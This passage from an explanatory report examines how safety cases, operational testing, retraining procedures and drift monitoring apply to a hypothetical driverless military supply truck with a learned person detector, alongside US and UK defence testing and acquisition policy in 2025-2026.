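Suppose the truck's testers distinguish four levels of light, three postures and five kinds of clothing, which make 60 combinations. Using combinatorial testing, a technique the manual names, they can cover every pair of features in only 20 encounters. These would include someone lying down at dusk, someone lying under a net, and someone under a net at dusk. But 40 of the 60 combinations would remain untested, perhaps including a soldier lying under a net at dusk. Even if the truck stops all 20 times, the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above 14 per cent. Coverage measures which conditions were tested, but testers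 still need repeated trials to estimate how often the truck fails, and the manual sets no threshold for either.

Live-fire testers, who examine how systems survive attack and how well weapons destroy their targets, must try to deceive the model, poison its data and extract information from it. This requirement to test against enemy action fills a gap that a military supplier would find in EASA's guidance.

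Once the system is in service, testers must make it possible to detect data drift, a change in the model's inputs, in good time. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan, and the programme manager must set criteria that trigger further operational testing. For the truck, suitable triggers might be a new camouflage pattern, a replacement camera or a unit that does more than a fifth of its driving at dusk. The manual also calls for support for automatic alerts and for reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

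The manual comes closest to requiring a safety argument in two places. The test strategy must explain how the programme will assess safety concerns in critical AI functions, and testers must develop a "rationale for system performance" across the full range of operating conditions. This rationale involves more than reporting scores, but it addresses whether the system is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal, with safety as only one consideration. A supplier who already had a British safety case could use much of it to meet these requirements, but an American programme can comply without writing one.

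### Advice in the 2025 guidebooks

Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, states in its slides that manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them. Even if a guidebook recommended writing an assurance case, a broader term that includes the safety case, the decision would therefore still depend on the programme and its contract.

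The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) advises testing early for human-machine teaming, calibrated trust and emergent behaviour. The results should shape both the system's design and the plan for using it, because later changes would require costly rework.

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine about as much as its reliability justifies. After a month without an accident, soldiers may start to cross in front of the truck without looking, which gives the detector more chances to miss someone. Emergent behaviour arises when parts or systems interact, such as when two trucks meet on a narrow track and each waits for the other to move.

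The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) addresses the problems of removing human operators or greatly reducing their role. The department recommends evaluating such systems repeatedly as their abilities grow. A driverless truck needs to be tested on many small tasks that a driver would do unprompted, such as wiping mud from the windscreen or asking a guard whether the road is closed.

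CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the main metrics together, because a technical score may not correspond directly to performance in operations. For example, a new model could improve the truck's mean average precision but also make the truck stop for more bushes, so that it delivered fewer loads.

### An operational test of the truck

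Suppose an ordinary supply company runs four production trucks for three weeks, eight hours a day, including night deliveries. The developers stay away, and the testers record 672 hours of driving.

The test is good at checking assumptions about common events. The supplier assumed one encounter with a person every ten hours, or about 67 in the test. If the testers count 200, the true rate is about three every ten hours, with a margin of error of roughly 14 per cent if the encounters are independent. To stay within 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, the truck may then fail in only one encounter in 30,000, rather than one in 10,000. Testing the detector on a track, even for years, would not have revealed the higher encounter rate.

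Real users also do things that engineers did not expect. If the safety monitor keeps stopping the truck for bushes, soldiers may cover the laser scanner with a tarpaulin or learn to switch the monitor off. A safety case that relied on the monitor to catch 99 of every 100 dangerous detector failures would then understate the rate of uncaught failures by a factor of 100. An independent tester who saw this would have found useful counter-evidence, because the supplier could redesign the monitor before anyone was hurt.

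Operational testers also assess whether the truck is effective enough to be useful. Suppose the company needs six deliveries a day to a post 10 kilometres away. One truck can drive the six round trips in 3 hours and 20 minutes at 10 metres per second, but needs about 22 hours at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. The testers might find the slow truck safe but ineffective, which a safety case would not necessarily reveal. The supplier should want to know this because a commander with an ineffective truck will be tempted to raise the speed limit on which the safety case depends.

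The test provides little evidence about rare failures. If the truck never fails to stop in 672 hours, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, 450 times the limit. A truck that fails once every 1,000 hours would have about an even chance of completing the test without a failure. Staged encounters would tighten the bound for the scenes staged, and simulated runs would help only to the extent that the simulator has been validated. The result also comes from one company of soldiers in one season, and they knew that testers were watching.

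The supplier should therefore use the operational test to check the assumptions in the safety case, such as how often people cross the road and whether crews leave the monitor on. The claim about 10⁻⁵ must still be supported by the monitor, the restrictions on use and the detector's own tests.

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The example truck is not a weapon. If the army mounted a gun on it that could select and fire at targets without further human action, a separate Department of Defense policy would apply, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023.

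Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The programme must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon realistically to show that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The programme must also minimise the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack. Senior officials review the weapon before development and again before deployment, as the Department of Defense explained when it revised the policy. Some weapons are exempt, including certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles.

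The review before deployment resembles British risk acceptance in that identifiable officials must be satisfied with the evidence. However, they judge it against a list of conditions, and the directive does not call for a safety case to argue that the evidence shows those conditions are met. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", though an urgently needed weapon may well have had the least testing.

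It is hard to tell how strictly the department applies the policy. Breaking Defense quoted an official statement implying that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review, either because none met the criteria or because those that did received waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has used the directive.

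On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the memorandum also requires annual reviews afterwards. Annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but developers who take three years to build a weapon could have to meet three versions of the rules.

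One purpose of the update is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the memorandum quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing or reduced human judgement over force. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Coons and Reed (2026), would put requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law, so that the department could not remove them by rewriting its own directive.

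### Cuts to the test office

Testing rules depend on people who can question a weak test plan. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026.

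The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left 30. A breakdown by GAO shows how the cuts fell on the office's main units:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
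| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The 37 posts missing from the first column probably belonged to units that the office closed. Military Times (2026) reports that the office eliminated two directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies. The truck would presumably fall to the land unit, which lost 15 of its 19 posts and has regained one.

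According to GAO, the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a net fall of 92. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90, which would leave 83, but GAO's table shows that 173 remained after the removals. "About 90" is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number removed, although it could be higher than 92 if the office also added programmes during the year.

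Some programmes were removed for reasons other than the cuts, including completed testing, cancellation, mergers and the office's judgement that it no longer needed to watch them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the office removed one of these, the GBU-57, a large bomb designed to destroy bunkers, after the Air Force dropped 14 on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and they worked as intended. Fourteen successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, so the decision is reasonable only if it also rests on earlier tests of the bomb.

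DOT&E plans to make more use of data from early operations, contractors and developmental tests. Early operational use is especially valuable for a learned component because it exposes the model to real conditions. But some failures are harder to notice than a bomb that doesn't explode. If a soldier steps out of a truck's way, the near miss may go unrecorded unless the supplier has built in a way to detect it.

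Although the list is shorter, the remaining staff have more to do. The number of listed programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts to about 3.8 by January 2026. This measure is rough, because the posts include administrators and leave out military staff and contractors. But the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

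Fast programmes receive the least oversight. Military Times reports that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Yet the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its work on these programmes. Action officers worry that the armed services could use this route to avoid testing that the law otherwise requires.

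A programme off the list may still be tested thoroughly, because the services have their own operational testers and Manual 5000.101 applies to every acquisition route. But the truck's programme would lose a central office that must approve its test plan and can report its faults to Congress without the army's permission. That loss matters most for learned components, because the manual lets each programme set its own adequacy measures and retest triggers, and an inexperienced programme office could set them too leniently.

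Hegseth said he made the cuts because the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and because the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the cuts streamlined some processes, but concluded that they also increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a weapon that had done so. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes, which are currently outside its formal mandate.

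## Keeping the safety case valid when the model is retrained

If the supplier retrains the detector after an operational test, the results apply to a model that the truck no longer carries. The supplier will still want to retrain, because soldiers get new uniforms, engineers replace cameras, and trials reveal people the detector misses. Each time, the supplier must work out how much of the old safety case still holds.

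### Why retraining differs from a patch

A software patch changes known lines of code. Suppose a programmer makes the truck wait for three closed readings of the bumper switch, instead of two, before it brakes. A reviewer can list the changed lines, find the other code that uses the same values and show that the steering code does not use them. The programmer still reruns the old tests because patches sometimes have side effects, but the reviewer has good reason to expect trouble in some places and not in others.

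Retraining can change any output because every picture passes through the same weights. Adjusting them to recognise one kind of person may alter the result for another. The small braking network from the earlier code coverage example missed a sentry standing still. Suppose the supplier adds pictures of sentries and retrains, which changes the final formula from *s* = *a* − 2*b* − 0.5 to *s* = *a* − 0.65. As before, the truck brakes if *s* is greater than 0.

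| Shape | *h* | *m* | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry standing still | 0.9 | 0 | −1.5, drives on | 0.15, brakes |
| Fence post | 0.8 | 0 | −1.5, drives on | −0.05, drives on |
| Crouching soldier, moving slowly | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.03, brakes | −0.12, drives on |

The new network finds the sentry and still ignores the post, as the supplier intended. But it misses a crouching soldier the old network found, although nobody added or removed any pictures of people crouching. Even retraining on identical pictures can produce a different model, because training usually starts from random weights.

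### Frozen versions and learning in service

The supplier could freeze the detector for the life of the truck. That keeps the safety argument simple, but the detector may perform worse as conditions change. The supplier could also retrain the detector in its own laboratory and release numbered versions, each frozen until replaced. Or it could let the detector on each truck update its weights as the truck drives.

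The FAA calls a model trained before deployment "learned AI" and one that adapts during operation "learning AI". According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA expects additional oversight of learning AI, through monitoring during use and continued safety evaluation. In Britain, the objective on adaptive behaviour in Def Stan 00-055 would also apply to a model that learns in service.

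Learning in service would be very hard to justify for the truck. Twenty trucks would soon carry 20 different models, each driven for only about 240 hours a month and changing throughout. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) proposes continuously combining existing evidence with new evidence about each adaptation. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a monitor and limiting how far the parameters may change. Engineers can set such limits for a braking distance, but nobody knows which ranges of a detector's weights are safe. The supplier should therefore release frozen versions.

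### The update procedure

Section 11 of Def Stan 00-056 covers changes to a system. It does not set out a procedure for retraining, but the Ministry of Defence's clauses and Bloomfield and colleagues' advice together suggest one:

1. Record the build. Clause 11.1 requires a build state definition, or exact configuration, for each delivered item. For each truck, this would identify the weights, the onboard computer and the software libraries, along with the pictures and training settings behind the weights.
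2. Compare the data and requirements with those of the previous version. Engineers list the pictures that they added, removed or relabelled and check whether the operating domain has grown. Under clause 11.4.5, they must also update the hazard analysis as necessary.
3. Trace the claims that the change touches. Retraining affects every claim about what the detector finds, but not the claim that a loaded truck stops within 20 metres on wet gravel.
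4. Run the old tests and some new ones. A fixed set of pictures gives a fair comparison between versions, while fresh pictures reveal whether developers have fitted the model to the fixed set.
5. Compare the two versions' errors case by case.
6. Release the new version to a few trucks first and monitor them. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this because engineers may not be able to predict the full effect of a change. The supplier must also check that trucks with different versions can work together safely.
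7. Keep a way back. Clause 11.7.4 requires the supplier to make a return to the previous configuration possible, so far as is reasonably practicable. The old weights must still run on the truck's current software, and somebody must check that the old version is safe in current conditions.

The fifth step matters because totals can hide new failures. Suppose the old version misses 100 people in 10,000 staged encounters and the new version misses 80, including 40 that the old version found. The update has then fixed 60 misses and introduced 40. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the overall improvement is probably real. But if most of the 40 newly missed people are kneeling, the supplier has created a weakness that soldiers used to the old version have no reason to expect.

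Clause 11.4.6 requires further revisions after any change that has an adverse effect on safety. It does not specify whether a lower total makes up for a new weakness. The supplier and the accountable person should settle this before the first update, for example by agreeing that performance may not fall by more than a stated amount for any posture or type of clothing.

The supplier must also keep the safety case and its report valid. Under a note to clause 11.7, the supplier should amend them immediately but may use some judgement, because updating documents costs money and leaving them unchanged makes the argument less accurate. According to another note, fast-paced development needs "greater emphasis" on managing change, but the note doesn't describe what that involves.

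### What monthly releases cost in evidence

Suppose the supplier releases a new version every month. In 30 days, 20 trucks that each drive eight hours a day log 4,800 hours. If no truck fails to stop and no evidence carries over from earlier versions, the zero-failure bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, 60 times the truck's limit. The count restarts with each version, so even ten years of driving without a failure would not support a lower rate for the version in use.

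Less frequent releases leave more time to gather evidence. The last column below adds a safety monitor that misses 1 in 100 of the detector's dangerous failures.

| Time between releases | Clean hours per version | Detector failures per hour supported | Truck failures per hour with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,800 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 months | 14,400 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
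| 6 months | 28,800 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 year | 58,400 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the monitor, even monthly releases would meet the truck's limit of 10⁻⁵. However, the monitor's miss rate may change with each new version of the detector, even if the laser scanner stays the same, because the detector may start to fail in scenes where the scanner also fails. The supplier must therefore retest the scanner in the scenes where the new version fails.

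If the hours accumulate only after release, the evidence also arrives late, because the supplier does not have a full month of it for a version until the day that version is replaced. The supplier could instead run the new version on the trucks for a month without connecting it to the brakes, while the old version drives. This delays each release by a month and requires a computer that can run both versions, but it tests the new detector in real conditions before anyone depends on it.

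### Carrying evidence to the next version

Some of the old evidence may count if the supplier can show that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a similar problem, a self-driving car moving from winter to summer in the same city. In its example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90 per cent confident that the car is no worse in summer than in winter.

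The claim was that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the lowest confidence in this claim consistent with the assessor's beliefs was 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 earlier winter scenarios, also without a failure, raised it to about 89.9 per cent. The paper estimates that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones. The benefit levels off as old evidence accumulates, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit it.

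If the truck's hours converted at the same rate, 4,800 hours on the previous version would count as about 580 on the new one. The supported failure rate would fall only from 6.3 to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This rough estimate is probably generous, because the car's software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Weather and traffic records can support a belief that summer is no worse than winter, but there are no comparable records for a new set of weights.

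Salako and Muhammad describe related research that also uses the assessor's confidence that the software contains no faults. This approach might suit a short program that reads a bumper switch, but it is of little help for the detector, which will always miss some people.

Recordings of past encounters are more useful. The detector works only from the camera's pictures, so the supplier can replay the recordings through the new version. At one encounter every ten hours, the fleet records about 5,840 in a year. If the new version finds everyone in them, the zero-failure bound supports a claim of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁵ detector failures per hour, a twelfth of the rate supported by one month of fresh driving.

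This works only if people check the recordings for anyone the old version missed, and if developers keep those recordings out of the training data. Developers will want to train on them, so the supplier must decide early which to set aside. Replay also fails where new evidence matters most. If the supplier retrains because of a new uniform, last year's recordings will not show it. If engineers replace the camera, the old recordings may no longer represent what the detector receives.

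### Drift monitoring as safety evidence

A safety case can become invalid even if the model stays the same. Drift monitoring compares the detector's inputs and outputs in service with those in its tests. Under clause 12.2.2 of Def Stan 00-056, the supplier must review the safety case against recorded data and identify where operations differ from the case's assumptions.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) discusses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that check whether a claim still holds. The truck might use these:

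| Claim or assumption | Measurement | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The truck meets one person every ten hours | Encounters across the fleet | More than 550 in a month, when 480 are expected |
| The tests contain enough pictures taken at dusk | Light level during driving | A larger share at dusk than in the test conditions |
| The detector fails dangerously at most 10⁻³ times per hour | Scanner stops for people the detector missed | 12 or more in a month, when the limit implies about 5 |

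The thresholds allow for chance. If the detector exactly met its limit and its failures were independent, 12 or more failures in a month would occur less than once in 200 months. This third measurement is the most useful because it counts actual failures, whereas a change in the light shows only that an assumption has failed, and the detector may still work well. But the scanner's log omits anyone both sensors missed, so the supplier also needs near-miss reports from soldiers.

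American testers must also plan to monitor drift and set triggers for retesting. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* reports that, in civil aviation, practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or depends on developers and operators. The truck's supplier would therefore have to justify its own triggers.

An alarm does not have to lead to retraining. A commander can halt dusk driving the same evening, but a new version of the model may take weeks to prepare and test.

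### Safety cases that are quicker to rebuild

Frequent releases also create a lot of paperwork. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs*, a 2024 presentation by Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, uses the term "assurance rot" and describes continuous evaluation as something engineers want but cannot do with today's assurance cases.

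Castillo-Effen proposes storing claims, arguments and evidence as linked data that a computer can search. After an update, a program could then list every claim that relies on the old detector's test report. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a tool that goes further by replacing a claim's old evidence with newly generated results. An engineer reviews the updated case before submitting it. That review would be essential for the truck, because a report of 80 misses could replace a report of 100 without anyone noticing the 40 broken encounters.

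Dividing the case into modules can also reduce the work. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues propose reusable arguments called "theories", each of which explains a method, the evidence it needs and the claims it can support. Experts could approve a theory once, and suppliers would then show that they had applied it correctly. The paper's example is a case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies small drones.

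For the truck, the supplier could replace the detector's module and keep the braking module unchanged if the new detector module supported the same claim under the same assumptions. The monitor's module is harder to separate because it includes a miss rate that may change with the detector.

CLARISSA was part of Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), a DARPA programme that aimed to automate the production, organisation and assessment of evidence. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* attributes slow approval to reliance on human evaluators and the lack of a sound way to reuse evaluations of individual components. GE Research (2022), which led one ARCOS project, said recertifying modest code changes could cost up to $5 million and take up to a year. As a contractor, it had an interest in presenting the problem as large.

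ARCOS has produced working tools, and Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announced a website that offers them. Judson (2024) reported in *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* that a DARPA official called the approach viable but asked whether the whole Pentagon could adopt it and whether people without doctorates could use it.

The clearest sign of adoption is ArcCert, a Lockheed Martin tool suite that builds assurance cases as developers produce software. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* (Castillo-Effen and Traub, 2026) reports that pilot projects have used it for certification against DO-178 and MIL-HDBK-516, the American military airworthiness handbook, and that users found preparation took less time and effort. This is the developer's own account, and its summary doesn't quantify the reduction.

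Automation would help less with the detector than with conventional code. Even if it cut the paperwork for a release from six weeks to one day, 20 trucks would still need 19 days to log the 3,000 failure-free hours that support a claim of at most 10⁻³ detector failures per hour.

### Language models that draft or criticise arguments

Large language models can write parts of a safety argument or look for defeaters. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA survey, found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested how well this works. In one test, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had written.

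Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown that the approach works. Many of the examples were small academic cases published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating its training data. They also doubted that automation would save much, since most of the work is thinking about the system rather than typing.

Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review four existing assurance cases, and an assessor rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95, when given detailed instructions and an example. GPT-4o averaged 3.59 with simple instructions. The models identified at least half of the duplicated elements in a case, but all four sometimes reported nonexistent faults or missed real ones. For example, in a case for a medical infusion pump, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that two claims with the same label both lacked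 evidence, when only one did.

The models' assessments of how good the cases were also differed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15.

Human reviewers can disagree nearly as much. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 AI-generated defeaters from cases for a car's cruise control and the collider's protection system. Two people had scored how well each defeater identified the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. When scoring the reason in the cruise control case, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as chance would produce.

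Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A program can therefore imitate the reviewers reasonably well, but when two experts disagree, it could match one of them and still be wrong.

Current models are much more capable than those Yu and colleagues tested, so the measured error rates probably overstate the errors a supplier would see today. Even with better models, though, what counts as a good defeater remains unsettled. The truck's supplier would take less risk by using a model to look for flaws in the safety case than to write it, because a false objection wastes a reviewer's time, while an invented test result could hide a missing test. Reviewers should write their own list of doubts before reading the model's, so that they do not just check its work.

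### When an update is worth the lost evidence

One argument for frequent updates is that a known fault endangers soldiers until somebody fixes it. Bloomfield and colleagues advise suppliers to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, which may be greater. Suppose a new unit accounts for a tenth of the truck's encounters and the detector misses half of its soldiers because of their uniforms. The detector then fails about 5 × 10⁻³ times per hour. A new version that had driven for a month without a failure, including around the new unit, would be far safer, even if its true failure rate were as high as 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which a month of such driving cannot rule out.

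Routine improvements are different. If the old version has driven for a year without a failure, that record supports a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Replacing it with a version that misses slightly fewer people in laboratory tests gives up most of that evidence for a small expected gain. The new version may well be better, but the accountable person would have much less reason to believe that it is.

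The case for updating the model is stronger when an enemy may try to deceive the detector. Hours of ordinary driving do not measure how easily someone can deceive it, so losing those hours as safety evidence matters less when the update closes a gap that an enemy could exploit.

The supplier should therefore save routine improvements for one or two releases a year and issue urgent fixes as soon as they pass the fixed and fresh tests. After an urgent fix, the trucks could run at walking pace, or only on fenced routes, until the new version has logged enough hours. The Ministry of Defence can also decline a change or restrict the equipment out of operational necessity. If it keeps an old version with a known fault, the safety case must record the fault and the measures that protect people from it.

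## What fast acquisition leaves time to show

A supplier can leave routine improvements for later releases, but the first version of the truck has to be ready when a unit needs it. Most of the evidence for its safety case comes after the supplier and buyer sign a contract, while many targets for fast acquisition cover only the months before.

### The fast routes

Britain has sorted its defence purchases into three segments since April 2026, and the United States has several fast routes. The British targets below come from *Desider* (2026), the magazine of Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry of Defence's purchasing body. The American limits come from instructions the Pentagon issued in 2019 and 2020.

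| Route | Time allowed | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK major platforms, such as ships and armoured vehicles | 2 years on average, down from 6 | Commissioning to contract |
| UK upgrades, such as sensors and weapons | 1 year on average, down from 3 | Commissioning to contract |
| UK rapid commercial exploitation, such as uncrewed systems and software | 3 months | One "acquisition cycle" |
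| US urgent capability | Under 2 years | Urgent need to use in the field |
| US middle tier, rapid prototyping | 5 years | Programme start to a prototype that troops can use |
| US middle tier, rapid fielding | 6 months, then up to 5 years in all | Programme start to first production, then to complete fielding |
| US software | 1 year | First spending to a usable release |

Tudor's *Segmentation Shake Up*, a law firm's briefing for suppliers, describes the target as contracting within three months, although the phrase "acquisition cycle" might suggest that troops receive the equipment by then. Naval Technology also lists all three British targets as contracting times. The ministry could therefore meet its target by signing a contract in month three, even if the supplier delivered the truck a year later.

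The improvement is also hard to measure. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) compares the three-month route with an earlier average of 6.5 years for contracts worth more than £20 million. That average presumably includes warships, so the comparison exaggerates the time saved on a small software purchase.

As one of three examples of the speed it wants, Defence Equipment & Support reports that the ministry met an urgent requirement for a hypersonic missile in five months, through a framework with 124 companies. The ministry probably delivered the framework in that time, not a missile, since the example is offered as evidence of faster contracting. In Project ASGARD, an army programme that includes AI decision support, soldiers received a working product for training in three months. Some faults that are acceptable in a training product would not be in a driverless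 truck.

The third example, the DragonFire laser weapon, is due on a Royal Navy destroyer in 2027, five years ahead of the original forecast. Its developers had been working on it since 2017 and had fired it at aerial targets by January 2024, before the contract to fit it to ships. Much of the evidence therefore already existed when the fast purchase began.

Shorter contracting could make the truck's safety case harder to write. Before they sign, the ministry and the supplier need to agree on the development standard, the safety evidence, and access to the training pictures and model weights. CSIS points out that the ministry's standard contract conditions were not designed for training data or model weights, so the buying team has to negotiate special terms in the same three months. Tudor warns that faster routes may leave less time for diligence and produce contracts that omit necessary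 work.

Britain can also buy equipment for a current or imminent operation as an urgent operational requirement, which the ministry now usually calls an urgent capability requirement. The deadline then depends on the operation, and staff have to do the safety work faster to meet it.

On 7 November 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "Warfighting Acquisition System" that favours commercial products and would accept equipment that meets about 85 per cent of a requirement and improve it later. For the truck, that is sensible if the missing 15 per cent is range or load, but not if it is the ability to recognise people lying down. In December, Congress directed the Pentagon to put whole portfolios of programmes under single executives, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. From the 2028 budget, each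 executive must set money aside to add new capabilities quickly. That money could pay for a better detector every year, but each new version also needs funding for trials.

### The American AI strategy of January 2026

In a memorandum signed on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Hegseth told senior officials that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). "Department of War" is the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

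The memorandum does not define "alignment". In AI research, the word usually refers to whether a system does what people intend, but in an office memorandum it could also mean agreement between departments. If Hegseth meant the research sense, he ranked the two risks the same way for every military use of AI, from a language model that drafts supply forms to a detector that determines whether a truck brakes. A safety case, by contrast, weighs the risks of one system in one setting.

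Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The order is ambiguous about testing. It could mean removing whatever delays tests, such as a shortage of test ranges, which would help the truck's supplier. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing rules are themselves obstacles. His speech three days later did not resolve the ambiguity. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks".

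The practical effect depends largely on a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. The Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems is department policy rather than statute, so the board could presumably waive the manual's rules on independent test data. Holland & Knight expects the board to shorten the time for contracting, testing and authorisation.

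Two other orders affect the evidence. The department wants to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. The order is aimed at general models such as chatbots. If a programme office applied it to the truck, 20 trucks could drive for at most 4,800 hours in total with each new detector, and less after allowing time to install it. The department also orders measures of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that this measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. They go slightly too far, because a measure of mission impact could expose a system that performs badly, but the memorandum doesn't order a count of accidents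 or near misses.

### Britain's review and the proposed sandbox

Britain is looking for ways to save time in its safety rules as well as its contracts. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) invited evidence from 20 February to 13 March. It covers safety and operating rules for development, testing, manufacture, integration and deployment, and leaves procurement rules to other reviews.

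In its description of the call, the Ministry of Defence acknowledges "the imperative of safety" but wants regulation to be "as permissive and simple as possible". It also links the review to a government-wide target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent. In six questions, the ministry asks about unreasonable burdens, obstacles to testing and limits on competition. It does not ask for cases where a rule has prevented an accident. Respondents could volunteer such cases, but companies that have lost time to a rule have more reason to write in than people who never learned that it protected them.

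The UK government also plans "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials during which it temporarily changes or suspends particular laws. Its *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) sets out the intended steps. The government identifies a legal obstacle and legislates for the sandbox, then businesses apply and agree the scope and safeguards. Their tests are monitored, and officials can pause or stop the trial. If the results show that the new approach is safe and effective, the government can propose making the legal change permanent.

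These powers depend on the Regulating for Growth Bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported after the King's Speech in May 2026 that the government expected to introduce the bill in the coming months. In July, the UK Defence Journal described it as already before Parliament and quoted a minister saying that its sandbox measures "would greatly assist" defence testing. Later documents describe it as legislation still to come. In *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), published in September, HM Treasury promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027.

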